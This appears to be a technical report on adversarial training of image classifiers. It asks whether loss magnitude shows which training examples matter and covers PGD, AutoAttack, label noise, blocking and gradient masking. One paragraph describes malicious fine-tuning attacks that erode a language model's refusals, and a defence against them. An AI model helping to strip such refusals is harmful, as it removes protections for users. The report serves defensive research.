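# Which examples matter most in adversarial training: loss magnitude and its alternatives

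## Adversarial training and what it means for an example to matter

Adversarial training teaches a classifier, usually an image classifier, to withstand small, deliberate changes to its inputs. An ordinary classifier can label a photograph correctly but mislabel a copy that looks identical to the human eye, because an attacker has shifted the pixels slightly in whatever direction most increases the model's error. Adversarial training trains the classifier on such copies, making new ones as the model changes.

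Some training images contribute more than others to a model's robustness, and removing some images can even make the model more robust. Knowing which images matter could save computation and might produce better models. The obvious measure of an image's importance is the size of its loss, the quantity that training reduces. Nearly all the evidence comes from image classifiers, especially on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images. The findings may not apply to models of text or sound.

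### The training procedure

A classifier takes an input x and computes one raw score, or logit, for each class. It predicts the class with the highest logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, L = −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the model gives to the input's label y. The loss is about 0.05 when p_y is 0.95 and about 3.9 when p_y is 0.02, and it grows without limit as p_y approaches zero.

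An adversarial perturbation δ is a change to the input that raises this loss. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make, measured under some norm. The most common choice for images is the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest absolute change to any pixel value. A budget of 8/255 lets each pixel value change by at most 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, framed the whole procedure as a min-max problem. Over a finite training set, with θ for the model's weights, it reads:

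min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation is the attack, which changes each image within the permitted limits to make the loss as high as possible. The outer minimisation is the training, which adjusts the weights to keep these worst-case losses low.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so training relies on an approximation called projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attack starts from a random point inside the budget and repeats one step:

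xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here ∇ₓL is the input gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel value would raise the loss. The sign function keeps the direction and discards the size, α is the step size, and Π moves any value outside the budget back to the nearest allowed value. For example, if a pixel value is 120 and the budget is 8, the value must stay between 112 and 128. If the random start puts it at 121 and the gradient stays positive, steps of size 2 move it to 123, 125 and 127. A fourth step would move it to 129, so the projection brings it back to 128. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of this size for CIFAR-10.

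The weight update then treats the perturbed images as if they were ordinary training data:

θ ← θ − η · average over the batch of ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ, y)

The learning rate η sets the step size, and the parameter gradient ∇_θ L is the derivative of one example's loss with respect to the weights. On the next batch, the attack starts again against the new weights. This update may not lower the worst-case loss, because changing the weights also changes the best attack. Danskin's theorem guarantees that it does if the loss is smooth and the attack finds an exact maximum. Neither condition holds for real networks, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in experiments by Mądry and colleagues.

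### Measuring robustness

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a specified attack and perturbation budget. The attack must be reported with the figure because different attacks give different results. One CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, but 56.1% under a single-step attack and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD with the same budget. Any such figure is an upper bound on accuracy against all perturbations within the budget, since an attack can miss a harmful perturbation that exists.

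PGD can also fail for reasons that have little to do with robustness. The input gradient of the cross-entropy shrinks towards zero as p_y approaches 1, so an extremely confident model gives the attack no direction to follow. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) demonstrated this on a published CIFAR-10 defence, where almost every entry of the input gradient was zero and PGD achieved very little. Dividing the logits by a constant, which changes none of the model's predictions, made the attack work.

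Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically and maximise different losses. The other two are FAB, which also uses gradients, and Square Attack, which only queries the model. When Croce and Hein ran the set on more than 50 published models, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported in nearly every case, and for 13 models the reduction exceeded 10%. They offer AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and do not argue that it is the strongest possible attack.

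Robust accuracy has improved, but much of the recent gain has come from training on more data. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists 98 robust CIFAR-10 models with an average accuracy of 53.44% under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255. The best model reaches 75.28%, along with 93.6% on clean images. According to the survey *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), one model needed 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to reach 74%, and the scaling law fitted to such runs predicts that reaching a plateau near 90% would take around 10³⁰ operations. These requirements are a good reason to study what individual images contribute.

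Longer training does not reliably help either. In ordinary deep learning, test performance usually improves or holds steady as the training loss falls. In adversarial training, robust accuracy on test data often falls late in training while the training loss keeps going down, an effect that Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. On CIFAR-10, their model's robust test error reached 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, but finished at 51.4%. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the error rose from 62.7% to 85.5%. Early stopping, which keeps the model from its best point in training, made plain PGD training perform as well as the more elaborate methods of the time. Fitting the hardest training examples is one suspected cause of robust overfitting.

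### Two objects called an example

In adversarial training, "example" can mean either the original labelled input, which never changes, or the perturbed copy that the attack makes from it, which exists for a single update and depends on the weights at that moment. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* that a tiny change in the weights can make the worst-case input jump from one part of the permitted region to another.

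Even with the model's weights fixed, one original image has many perturbed copies. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around the same image. The resulting images were about as far apart as random points in the region would be, but their losses were nearly the same. It is therefore reasonable to speak of *the* adversarial loss of an image for a given model and attack, even though the image has no single adversarial version.

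In adversarial training, each perturbed copy keeps the label of the original example. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) argue in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* that this is a source of error, because the perturbation can change how well the label fits. A correctly labeled photograph can therefore produce a training input whose label is doubtful. When someone proposes dropping an example, it matters whether they mean dropping the photograph for all of training or dropping one perturbed copy of it from one batch.

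### Three senses of importance

An example may be important because it contributes a lot to the current update. The natural measure is the length of its parameter gradient, multiplied by any weight that the training procedure gives it. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (2021) applied this idea to ordinary training with a score called GraNd, the expected length of an example's gradient early in training. The CIFAR-10 images with the lowest scores were simple, typical pictures of their class, while those with the highest were blurrier, or showed the object from a strange angle or against an unexpected background. An example's contribution also depends on the direction of its gradient, because the update averages the gradients of a batch, and a long gradient that points against the others mainly cancels part of their effect.

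An example may also be important because an attack can easily make the current model misclassify it. This vulnerability can be measured by whether the attack succeeds or, more finely, by how many PGD steps it needs to succeed. *Understanding the Interaction of Adversarial Training with Noisy Labels* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) adopts the step count from earlier work. Judging by this attack alone, an image misclassified after the first step is close to the model's decision boundary, and one still classified correctly after all the steps is farther away.

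The remaining sense concerns the finished model. Train once with the example and once without it, keep everything else the same, and compare the robust accuracy on test data:

importance of example i = R(all the data) − R(all the data except i)

An example's effect on training can be measured as R with the example minus R without it, where R is robust accuracy at the end of training. Changing the example's weight instead of removing it gives a graded version of this measure. Unlike gradient length or the number of attack steps, the difference can be negative, which means that robust accuracy is higher without the example.

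Whole groups of images can have negative importance in this sense. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a CIFAR-10 model that reached 51.80% robust accuracy on the full training set. Training without the 10,000 easiest images lowered robust accuracy to 49.71%, while training without the 10,000 hardest, the ones that models got wrong most often during training, raised it to 53.36%. Removing the hardest images also lowered clean accuracy from 87.19% to 84.70%, so images that reduce robust accuracy can still help a model recognise ordinary pictures.

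### A mislabelled image

A wrong label is the simplest way to see how these senses differ. Suppose a model gives a clear photograph of a cat probabilities of 0.95 for cat, 0.02 for dog and 0.03 for frog. With the label "cat", the loss is 0.05. If the same photograph is mislabelled "dog", the loss rises to 3.9, even though the model hasn't changed.

The gradient with respect to the weights grows as well. The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the one-hot label. EL2N, an easily computed proxy for gradient length, is based on the length of this vector. *Coresets from Trajectories* (2025) defines it as the expected size of this prediction error early in training. The length is about 0.06 for the cat labelled "cat" and about 1.37 for the cat labelled "dog", more than twenty times as much. The mislabelled image is also as vulnerable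 as an image can be by the step-counting measure, because the model already predicts a different class from the label and the attack needs no steps. Both measures would rank the image near the top of the list.

Yet learning a mislabelled example does harm. In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) found such examples in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and proved that fitting them can leave a classifier open to attack. Suppose that much of the data falls into a limited number of small balls of radius ρ, each containing a single class. Given enough samples, even a low rate of random label errors will very probably put a wrong label in every ball. A classifier that fits all its training labels is then wrong at some point in each ball, and every other point in the ball is within 2ρ of it. An attacker who can move inputs by up to 2ρ can therefore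 defeat the classifier on everything in those balls, even if its accuracy on clean test images is excellent. In a small experiment on two kinds of digit, most of the successful adversarial inputs lay close to mislabelled training points of the opposite class, as measured in the network's internal representation.

The theorem applies only to a model that fits the wrong labels, and adversarial training only partly resists fitting them. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST. An ordinary network fitted the entire training set, while an adversarially trained one misclassified 997 training images, 994 of them from the randomised group. That group contained 9,000 of MNIST's 60,000 training images, so the network had still learned most of the random labels. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that test accuracy peaks before the network fits the noisy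 part of the data, so early stopping can avoid some of the damage from an image whose gradient was large from early on.

The harm a wrong label does also depends on the image. When Lee and colleagues randomised the labels of the 5,000 easiest CIFAR-10 images, robust accuracy declined steadily during training. When they did the same to the 5,000 hardest, robust accuracy hardly changed. They argue that the hard images contributed nothing to robustness even with the right labels, so randomising the labels did no further harm, whereas removing the images would have helped. The source of the error also matters. In the experiments in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022), natural labelling mistakes hurt robustness less than uniformly random errors. Our cat labelled "dog" is therefore a clear-cut case, and real datasets contain many milder ones.

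A large gradient together with high vulnerability is not a reliable sign that an example is mislabelled, because rare but correctly labelled images can show the same pattern. Sanyal and colleagues found that robust training tends to leave both kinds of image unlearned. The current loss and gradient may therefore not distinguish an unusual breed of dog from a mislabelled cat, even though only the dog might help the model classify similar dogs in the test set.

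People run adversarial training to get a robust model, so a large update or an easily attacked image matters only to the extent that it changes the final model. This report therefore judges gradient length and vulnerability against an example's effect on final robust accuracy, which is what "importance" means when the word is used alone. Measuring that effect requires specifying the attack, its budget, and whether "final" refers to the last set of weights or the best one before robust overfitting began.

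It also requires by far the most computation of the three to measure. Scoring every CIFAR-10 image directly would take 50,000 extra training runs, and the effect of a single image would usually be too small to distinguish from random variation between runs. Researchers instead remove thousands of images at a time, which measures the group's effect but reveals little about any one image. To score individual images, they resort to quantities produced during training, of which the loss takes the least computation to obtain.

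## Loss magnitude as a measure of importance

In ordinary, non-adversarial training, the argument for ranking examples by loss has three premises: high-loss examples cause large updates, large updates mean the model still has something to learn from those examples, and learning it improves performance on new data. Good evidence supports the first premise. The other two depend on the dataset and can fail badly when part of the data is corrupt.

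### Loss and the size of the update

The derivative of the cross-entropy loss L with respect to the true class's logit has size 1 − p_y, which equals 1 − e^(−L). This error signal is about 0.05 when the loss is 0.05, 0.5 when the loss is 0.69, and 0.98 when the loss is 3.9. A low loss therefore means a weak signal, but the signal levels off at high losses, so doubling the loss from 3.9 to 7.8 strengthens it by only 2%. The parameter gradient also depends on how strongly the weights affect the logits for that image, which the loss does not measure. In a linear model, for example, the gradient's length is 1 − e^(−L) times the length of the input vector, so a dark image produces a smaller update than a bright one with the same loss.

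Jiang, Wong and colleagues (2019), in *Accelerating Deep Learning by Focusing on the Biggest Losers*, built a training method on this relationship. Their method, Selective-Backprop, computes the loss of every image but the gradient of only some, which saves time because the gradient takes about twice as long. It compares each image's loss with the losses of recent images and keeps the image with probability

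P = (percentile of the loss)^β

With β = 1, an image with the median loss has a 50% chance of selection, and the method keeps about half of all images. With β = 2, that chance falls to 25%, and the method keeps about a third.

Leaving out the low-loss images changed the update surprisingly little. On CIFAR-10, a gradient computed from only the highest-loss tenth of the data had the same sign as the full gradient in more than 80% of its components. After the first epoch (one pass through the training set), this high-loss gradient was also closer in direction to the full gradient than one computed from a random subset.

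The time savings were largest on SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 photographs of street numbers, where Selective-Backprop came within 10% of ordinary training's final error 3.4 times as fast as ordinary training did. On CIFAR-10 it was 1.4 times as fast. However, ordinary training reached lower errors than Selective-Backprop when given enough time. When Jiang and colleagues kept only a fifth of the CIFAR-10 images, the method's error stayed at least 0.92 percentage points above ordinary training's final error. These results show that low-loss images are often redundant, but don't establish that high-loss images make the finished model better.

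### Loss that training cannot usefully reduce

An image can have a high loss because the model has not learned it yet, or because its label is wrong. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, separate the two cases with the help of a second model:

reducible loss = loss under the current model − loss under a model trained only on other data

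The cat photograph labelled "dog" has a loss of 3.9 under the current model. A model trained on other photographs would probably also classify it as a cat, so its loss would be about 3.9 too, and the difference between the two losses would be close to zero. An unusual but correctly labelled photograph of a dog might have a loss of 3.9 under the current model and 0.4 under the other one, leaving a difference of 3.5 that training could remove.

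To compare reducible loss with plain loss, Mindermann and colleagues drew a large random batch at each step and trained on the tenth of it with the highest scores. With half of CIFAR-10's training images, plain loss reached 90% test accuracy and random selection 87%. When they randomly changed 10% of the labels, plain loss ended at 28%, random selection at 85% and reducible loss at 91%. If a tenth of the labels are wrong, the highest-loss tenth of a batch can consist almost entirely of mislabelled images. Plain loss can also do badly without added label noise. On CINIC-10, a larger ten-class collection, it reached 36% with the original labels, while random selection reached 80%.

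In *When does loss-based prioritization fail?*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2021) tested the premise more systematically by corrupting 25% or 50% of CIFAR-10's training images. They gave the images random labels, scrambled their pixels with one fixed permutation, or replaced them with random noise of the same mean and variance. In each case, a person could no longer match the image to its label. On each version of the data, they compared standard training with Selective-Backprop and with an importance-sampling method by Katharopoulos and Fleuret. The latter selects images in proportion to their loss, but only when it estimates that doing so will speed up training.

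Hu and colleagues trained a large residual network for 100 epochs and averaged five runs. They measured speed by how many images each method computed gradients for before its test error fell to 1.2 times the best error of standard training on the same data. The lowest test errors, in percent, were:

| Method | Clean data | 50% random labels | 50% scrambled pixels | 50% noise images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
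| Standard training | 4.28 | 13.27 | 6.88 | 6.72 |
| Selective-Backprop, keeping half | 4.26 | 14.66 | 7.71 | 8.47 |
| Selective-Backprop, keeping a third | 4.39 | 33.73 | 9.95 | 17.92 |
| Importance sampling, keeping a third at most | 4.81 | 13.20 | 6.95 | 6.89 |

On clean data, Selective-Backprop tripled the speed by keeping a third of the images, and raised the error by about 0.1 percentage points. With the same setting, it missed the target error on every corrupted dataset, even at 25% corruption. When it kept half of the images, it reached the target in five of the six corrupted cases, usually twice as fast as standard training, but its lowest error was worse than standard training's in all six. Importance sampling stayed close to standard training on the corrupted data and gave almost no speedup. Hu and colleagues think it had switched itself off for most steps.

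They attribute the damage to corrupted images taking the place of useful ones. Their records of the training batches support this, since under both methods corrupted images made up a larger share of the selected images than of the data. They also tried ranking images by the entropy of the model's prediction, a measure of uncertainty that ignores the label. The cat photograph, with probabilities of 0.95, 0.02 and 0.03, has an entropy of 0.23 whether its label is "cat" or "dog", well below the maximum of 1.10 for three classes. With half of the labels random, entropy-based selection reached the target twice as fast as standard training. With noise images it did slightly worse than loss-based selection, probably because the model's predictions for pure noise are uncertain, so those images still rank highly.

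Few curated datasets are as corrupt as these. Jiang and colleagues found that Selective-Backprop coped with wrong labels on 1% or 10% of CIFAR-10 and that its final error rose only at 20%. Selection by loss alone collapsed at 10% in Mindermann and colleagues' experiment, but it kept strictly the top tenth of each batch, whereas Selective-Backprop kept a third and chose partly by chance. The harm from wrong labels seems to depend on how strictly a method selects as well as on how many labels are wrong.

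### Whether learning an example helps

A correctly labelled image that the model can learn may still do little for test accuracy if few test images resemble it. Mindermann and colleagues made a version of CIFAR-100 in which 20 classes kept all their images and the other 80 kept only 6%. Loss-based selection chose more images from the rare classes than random selection did. Much of the extra training on rare classes is wasted if they are equally rare in the test data, though it may be worthwhile if mistakes on rare classes matter as much as mistakes on common ones.

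Training on high-loss images also appears to help with hard new ones. Jiang and colleagues compared two models after ten epochs on the test images around the 20th percentile of each model's confidence in the right answer. The model trained with Selective-Backprop classified 29% of them correctly, and the ordinary model 3%.

*Data-Efficient Training by Evolved Sampling* (Cheng, Li and Bian, 2025) gives a theoretical argument for weighting examples by loss. In an idealised form of gradient descent, such weighting has a better convergence bound than equal weighting if every example's loss is convex and some setting of the model's parameters brings all the losses to zero. However, the bound concerns training loss, so a model that had memorised every wrong label would still satisfy it. In the paper's experiments, loss-weighted sampling cut the time needed to fine-tune a large image model on ImageNet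 by 36% and lowered accuracy from 84.4% to 84.3%. On GLUE, a collection of language tasks, it lowered the average score from 83.4 to 82.6, and the score on one of the tasks from 74.0 to 69.6.

Results from language models are similarly mixed. *DataFlex* (2026) describes a method by Sow and colleagues that gives higher-loss samples more weight and improves overall performance. In *No Train No Gain* (2023), however, Selective-Backprop reached a validation loss of 2.18 after 24 hours of training, compared with 2.10 for the baseline. *DomainPilot* (2026) argues that the loss of a text sample mixes novelty, noise, the difficulty of its domain and the instability of short texts. *Predictive Batch Scheduling* (2026) points out that losses are a poor guide to difficulty early in training, because the model is still close to random.

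### The effect of an attack on a linear model

Adversarial training has these problems too, along with the effect of the perturbation, which is easiest to calculate for a linear model with two classes. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the model's score be wᵀx + b. The clean margin is m = y(wᵀx + b), which is positive when the model classifies x correctly, and the clean loss is log(1 + exp(−m)).

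A perturbation δ changes the margin by y·wᵀδ, which is the sum of y·wⱼ·δⱼ over all pixel values j. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attack can set each δⱼ independently to anything between −ε and ε. Setting δⱼ to −ε·y·sign(wⱼ) lowers the margin by ε|wⱼ|, the most that one pixel value can contribute. The total drop is ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and the adversarial loss is

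log(1 + exp(−m + ε‖w‖₁))

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced this loss but mistakenly left the label out of the perturbation. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (Galloway, Tanay and Taylor, 2018) corrected the omission. For a linear model, one step along the sign of the input gradient finds the exact maximum, so a multi-step search is unnecessary. Goodfellow and colleagues applied that step to a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. With a budget of 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the error rose from 1.6% to 99%.

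The term ε‖w‖₁ depends on the budget and the weights, but not on the example. The attack therefore lowers every margin by the same amount. If ε‖w‖₁ = 2, three examples might look like this:

| Clean margin | Clean loss | Adversarial margin | Adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.018 | 2 | 0.127 |
| 1 | 0.313 | −1 | 1.313 |
| −1 | 1.313 | −3 | 3.049 |

Clean loss, adversarial loss and margin all rank the examples the same way, so the attack adds no information to the ranking. This also holds for other norms. In the general formula given by Liu and colleagues, a different norm of w replaces ‖w‖₁, but the drop in margin is still equal for every example.

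The attack does change how unequal the updates are. The error signals of the examples with margins 4 and 1 differ by 0.25 on clean inputs and by 0.61 under attack. Lee and colleagues prove that, in a linear model, an attack also widens the gap between the gradient lengths of a hard and an easy example if the drop in margin is smaller than the two examples' average distance from the decision boundary. With a much larger drop, the gap closes again because both error signals approach 1. The paper's measurements on CIFAR-10 fit the theorem. As the training budget rose from 0 to 8/255, the average prediction error grew considerably on the 10,000 hardest images but stayed small on the 10,000 easiest.

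The equal drop relies on having only two classes. With more, the attack can reduce the true class's lead over class k by up to ε‖w_y − w_k‖₁, which varies between pairs of classes. The equal drop also relies on the attack using its full budget on every pixel. A pixel that is already black cannot get darker, so real images don't all lose exactly the same amount.

At very large perturbation budgets, all examples can have the same loss, so loss can't rank them. Liu and colleagues prove that for a linear model with three or more classes, setting all the weights to zero is an optimal solution when the budget is large enough. The model then gives every class the same probability, and with ten classes every example has a loss of 2.30. Loss can also stop indicating importance in deep networks, if they learn to keep attacks from reaching high loss.

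### Sensitivity in a nonlinear model

In a deep network, the same budget can lower one image's margin much more than another's. Let s be an example's local sensitivity, the worst-case drop in its margin per unit of budget. For small budgets, s is approximately ‖∇ₓm‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the margin's input gradient, for the same reason that ‖w‖₁ appeared in the linear case. With two classes, the adversarial loss becomes

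log(1 + exp(−m + εs))

With more than two classes, this expression is a lower bound, because every wrong class adds to the loss. Unlike in the linear formula, s depends on the example as well as the model, so ranking examples by adversarial loss can give a different order than ranking them by clean loss.

Measurements in *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) suggest that sensitivity varies. On CIFAR-10 test images, the input gradient of the loss was much larger for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones. This overstates the variation in sensitivity, however, because the input gradient of the loss is the gradient of the margin multiplied by the error signal, which is stronger for misclassified images. The gradients were also much larger in undefended models than in adversarially trained ones. Confidence is less likely to explain this difference, because undefended models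 are usually more confident, which shrinks the gradient on correctly classified images.

### Two examples with the same adversarial loss

Suppose example A has a clean margin of 4, which the attack can lower by εs = 4, and example B has a clean margin of 0.5, which the attack can lower by 0.5. Both end with an adversarial margin of zero and a loss of log 2, or 0.693. Without the attack, the model gives A's label a probability of 0.98 and B's label a probability of 0.62. A has a high adversarial loss because the model is very sensitive to small changes around it, while B has one because its clean margin is already small.

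The tie exists only at this budget. If each example's sensitivity stays the same, changing the budget has the following effect:

| Budget | Loss of A | Loss of B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.018 | 0.474 |
| Half | 0.127 | 0.576 |
| Full | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Double | 4.018 | 0.974 |

With the same images and model, B appears far more important than A at half the budget, and the order reverses at double the budget.

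A and B also need different improvements. Training can reduce A's loss by making the model less sensitive near A, whereas B mainly needs a larger margin. A is unlikely to be mislabelled, because the model confidently predicts its label on the clean image, but B could be ambiguous or mislabelled. The adversarial loss gives both the same error signal, 0.5, so it doesn't show which would improve robust accuracy more. *Are Adversarial Examples Created Equal?* (Zeng, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) proposes weights that shrink as the adversarial margin grows, but these wouldn't help either, because they would be equal for A and B.

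Computing the clean loss as well would distinguish A from B. With two classes, the clean loss determines m exactly, and comparing it with the adversarial loss gives the drop in margin. But that drop depends on the strength of the attack as well as the model's sensitivity. If PGD achieves a fraction q of the largest possible drop, the measured loss is log(1 + exp(−m + qεs)). With q = 0.75 for both examples, A's loss is 0.313 and B's is 0.633. A weak attack makes sensitive examples look easier than they are, but has much less effect on the measured loss of examples that are hard without any attack.

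*Dynamic Efficient Adversarial Training Guided by Gradient Magnitude* (2021) treats a small input gradient at the perturbed image as a sign that the attack has nearly reached a local optimum. But the gradient can also be tiny when the model is overconfident, as in the defence that Croce and Hein broke.

A strong attack with a large budget can also raise the loss by making the original label wrong. Galloway and colleagues point out that if the budget exceeds an image's distance from an accurate decision boundary, the attack can turn the image into a real member of the other class. Training on that image with its original label then teaches the model something false. They argue that the budget should depend on how far each example is from the average of its class. A single adversarial loss therefore depends on the difficulty of the example, the model's sensitivity around it and the strength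 of the attack, and any of these can make it high.

### A ranking that changes during training

The mixture also shifts as the weights change. If an update halves the model's sensitivity near A, A's adversarial loss falls from 0.693 to 0.127, though its clean margin is still 4. Rankings also change in non-adversarial training. Jiang and colleagues found that an image's chance of selection fluctuated more under Selective-Backprop than in training without it, because an image's loss can rise while the method skips it. But the changes were slow enough that they could reuse each image's loss for three epochs, which cut training time by a further 26% on average with little effect on the final error.

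Averaging is another way to cope with fluctuating losses. Cheng and colleagues combined each example's current loss with a running average of its past losses, and made no selection in the first and last 5% of epochs. Their method had an average GLUE score of 83.9, compared with 82.6 for plain loss weighting and 83.4 for uniform sampling.

Adversarial training has a further problem that averaging cannot fix. Liu and colleagues prove that, for a smooth network, a small change in the weights changes the adversarial loss only slightly but can make its gradient with respect to the weights change abruptly, because the worst-case input can also change abruptly. The largest possible jump in the gradient grows in proportion to the budget. An image's loss can therefore stay almost the same after an update while its gradient points in a quite different direction. This weakens the link between loss and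 update, which was the best-supported premise in ordinary training. The instability does not necessarily fade as training continues. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the gradient had almost vanished by the end of ordinary training, but in adversarial training it remained larger, and it increased with the budget.

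## Blocking: how a model learns to resist high-loss attacks

Successful adversarial training lowers the loss that attacks can reach. A network can become so insensitive to small changes in an image that no attack within the perturbation budget raises the loss on that image much. A ranking by adversarial loss would then put the image near the bottom, even if training on it made the network insensitive to those changes.

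This learned resistance has no established name, so we call it "blocking" here. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) uses the word to mean stopping attacks that aim for a particular wrong class. Attacks use the gradient with respect to the input, while training uses the gradient with respect to the parameters. The paper argues that both rely on the same gradient, and that a network protected from targeted attacks would therefore lose its ability to learn. But in a linear model, the input gradient is the error signal times the weights, and the parameter gradient is the error signal times the input, so a model with very small weights can resist small perturbations and still learn.

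The argument that blocking makes loss a poor guide to importance rests on several related findings, and not on a direct experiment.

### Two ways to lower adversarial loss

With two classes, the adversarial loss is roughly log(1 + exp(−m + εs)), where m is the clean margin and εs is the most an attack can reduce it. Training can lower this loss by raising m or by blocking, which means lowering εs.

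Suppose an image starts with m = 4 and εs = 6, which gives a loss of 2.127. Three different changes bring the measured loss down to 0.313:

| | Clean margin | Largest possible drop | Drop the attack finds | Measured loss | True worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4 | 6 | 6 | 2.127 | 2.127 |
| Larger margin | 7 | 6 | 6 | 0.313 | 0.313 |
| Lower sensitivity | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0.313 | 0.313 |
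| Weaker attack | 4 | 6 | 3 | 0.313 | 2.127 |

In the last row, the model is as vulnerable as it was at the start, but the attack finds only half of the available drop. Someone who sees only the measured loss cannot tell this case from the two real improvements.

The update doesn't separate the two real improvements either. Differentiating the loss with respect to the weights gives

∇_θ L = (1 − e^(−L)) · (∇_θ(εs) − ∇_θ m)

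A gradient step therefore lowers the sensitivity and raises the margin at the same time, by amounts that depend on how strongly the weights affect each. The error signal, which scales the gradient, falls from 0.88 to 0.27 as the loss falls from 2.127 to 0.313, whether the drop in loss comes from lower sensitivity or a larger margin.

Li and Spratling (2025), in *Robust shortcut and disordered robustness*, describe the pressure on sensitivity in a more general form. If the attack moves every pixel value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss, then to a first approximation

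adversarial loss ≈ clean loss + ε · Σⱼ |∂L/∂xⱼ|

Training on perturbed images is much like ordinary training with a penalty on large input gradients. This approximation leaves out the curvature of the loss, which matters a lot when the attack is crude.

The same reasoning applies when the attack gets a direction wrong. Suppose the derivative of the loss with respect to one pixel value is 2, and the attack moves that value by ε the wrong way, which lowers the loss by 2ε. Training can lower the measured loss further by increasing the derivative to 3, which makes the model more sensitive to a correct attack. Li and Spratling point out that these gradients can grow large if the attack keeps making the same mistake. A weak attack can therefore underestimate a model's vulnerability and, when used in training, increase it.

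Something like the split between margin and sensitivity also appears in language models. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes PATCHER, a method for training a model to keep refusing unsafe requests even after an attacker has fine-tuned it. The attack changes the model's weights rather than its input. As training progressed, the loss on the desired refusals at the start of each simulated attack fell, which corresponds loosely to a larger margin. The attacks also raised that loss more and more slowly, and eventually more slowly than in a model with ordinary fine-tuning, which corresponds to lower sensitivity. Recording the loss at several stages of the attack made both changes visible.

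### Insensitivity taken to the extreme

A model that ignores its input completely is immune to perturbation and useless as a classifier. Large budgets push linear models towards this state, as Liu and colleagues proved when they showed that all-zero weights become optimal. A two-class linear model without a bias term shows why. Multiplying all the weights by γ multiplies both the clean margin and the attack's effect by γ, so the loss becomes

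log(1 + exp(−γ(m − εs)))

If the clean margin m is larger than εs, increasing the weight scale γ lowers the loss. With m = 4 and εs = 6, shrinking the weights lowers it instead, from 2.127 at γ = 1 to 1.313 at γ = 0.5 and 0.693 at γ = 0. Over a whole training set, zero is the best scale whenever the average clean margin is no larger than εs. Liu and colleagues define the set of weight directions that meet this condition and prove that it grows with the budget ε until it contains every direction.

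The theorem doesn't cover deep networks, but the CIFAR-10 experiments showed a milder version of the effect. The experiments tracked the first 2,000 updates of an 18-layer residual network at perturbation budgets from 0 to 8/255. With larger budgets, the parameter gradients were smaller, the weights stayed closer to their starting values, and the robust training error fell more slowly. In some experiments, training failed entirely and the model gave every input the same prediction.

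Dead neurons, hidden units that output zero whatever the perturbation, are one way this can happen. Because perturbations don't affect them, adversarial training implicitly favours them. A few do little harm, but if every neuron in a layer is dead for every training image, no gradient reaches the layers before it, and the layers after it produce a constant output. Liu and colleagues say this usually happens in narrow networks with large perturbation budgets.

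Even a strong attack cannot raise the constant model's loss on any image, because the model gives the same output for every input. Low sensitivity is therefore useful only if the model still responds to the differences between classes.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking produces the last row of the table above. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) defines it as a wrong estimate of the model's gradient during an attack with full access to the model, which makes the model look more robust than it is. In that paper's experiments with classifiers for voting data, some gradients were exactly zero because the networks were so confident that the limited precision of computer arithmetic rounded their two output probabilities to exactly 1 and 0.

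Multiplying all the logits for the invented image by 10 gives m = 40 and εs = 60. The predictions stay the same, and so do the perturbations that change them. But in 32-bit arithmetic, a two-class probability rounds to 1 once the margin passes about 17. Unless PGD's random start lands where the margin is much smaller, the attack has no gradient to follow and measures a loss of about zero, although the true worst-case loss is 20. This is why dividing the logits by a constant made the attack work on the overconfident defence that Croce and Hein broke.

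With blocking, the worst-case loss really is low, and a better attack doesn't raise it much. Researchers therefore test for masking by making the attack stronger or changing its method. *MemLoss* (2025) uses more PGD steps and random restarts against one of its CIFAR-10 models. Robust accuracy falls only slightly, which the paper presents as evidence against masking. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) raises the number of steps from 10 to as many as 500. Accuracy falls sharply for two earlier training methods, MART and UIAT, but is more stable for the paper's own method.

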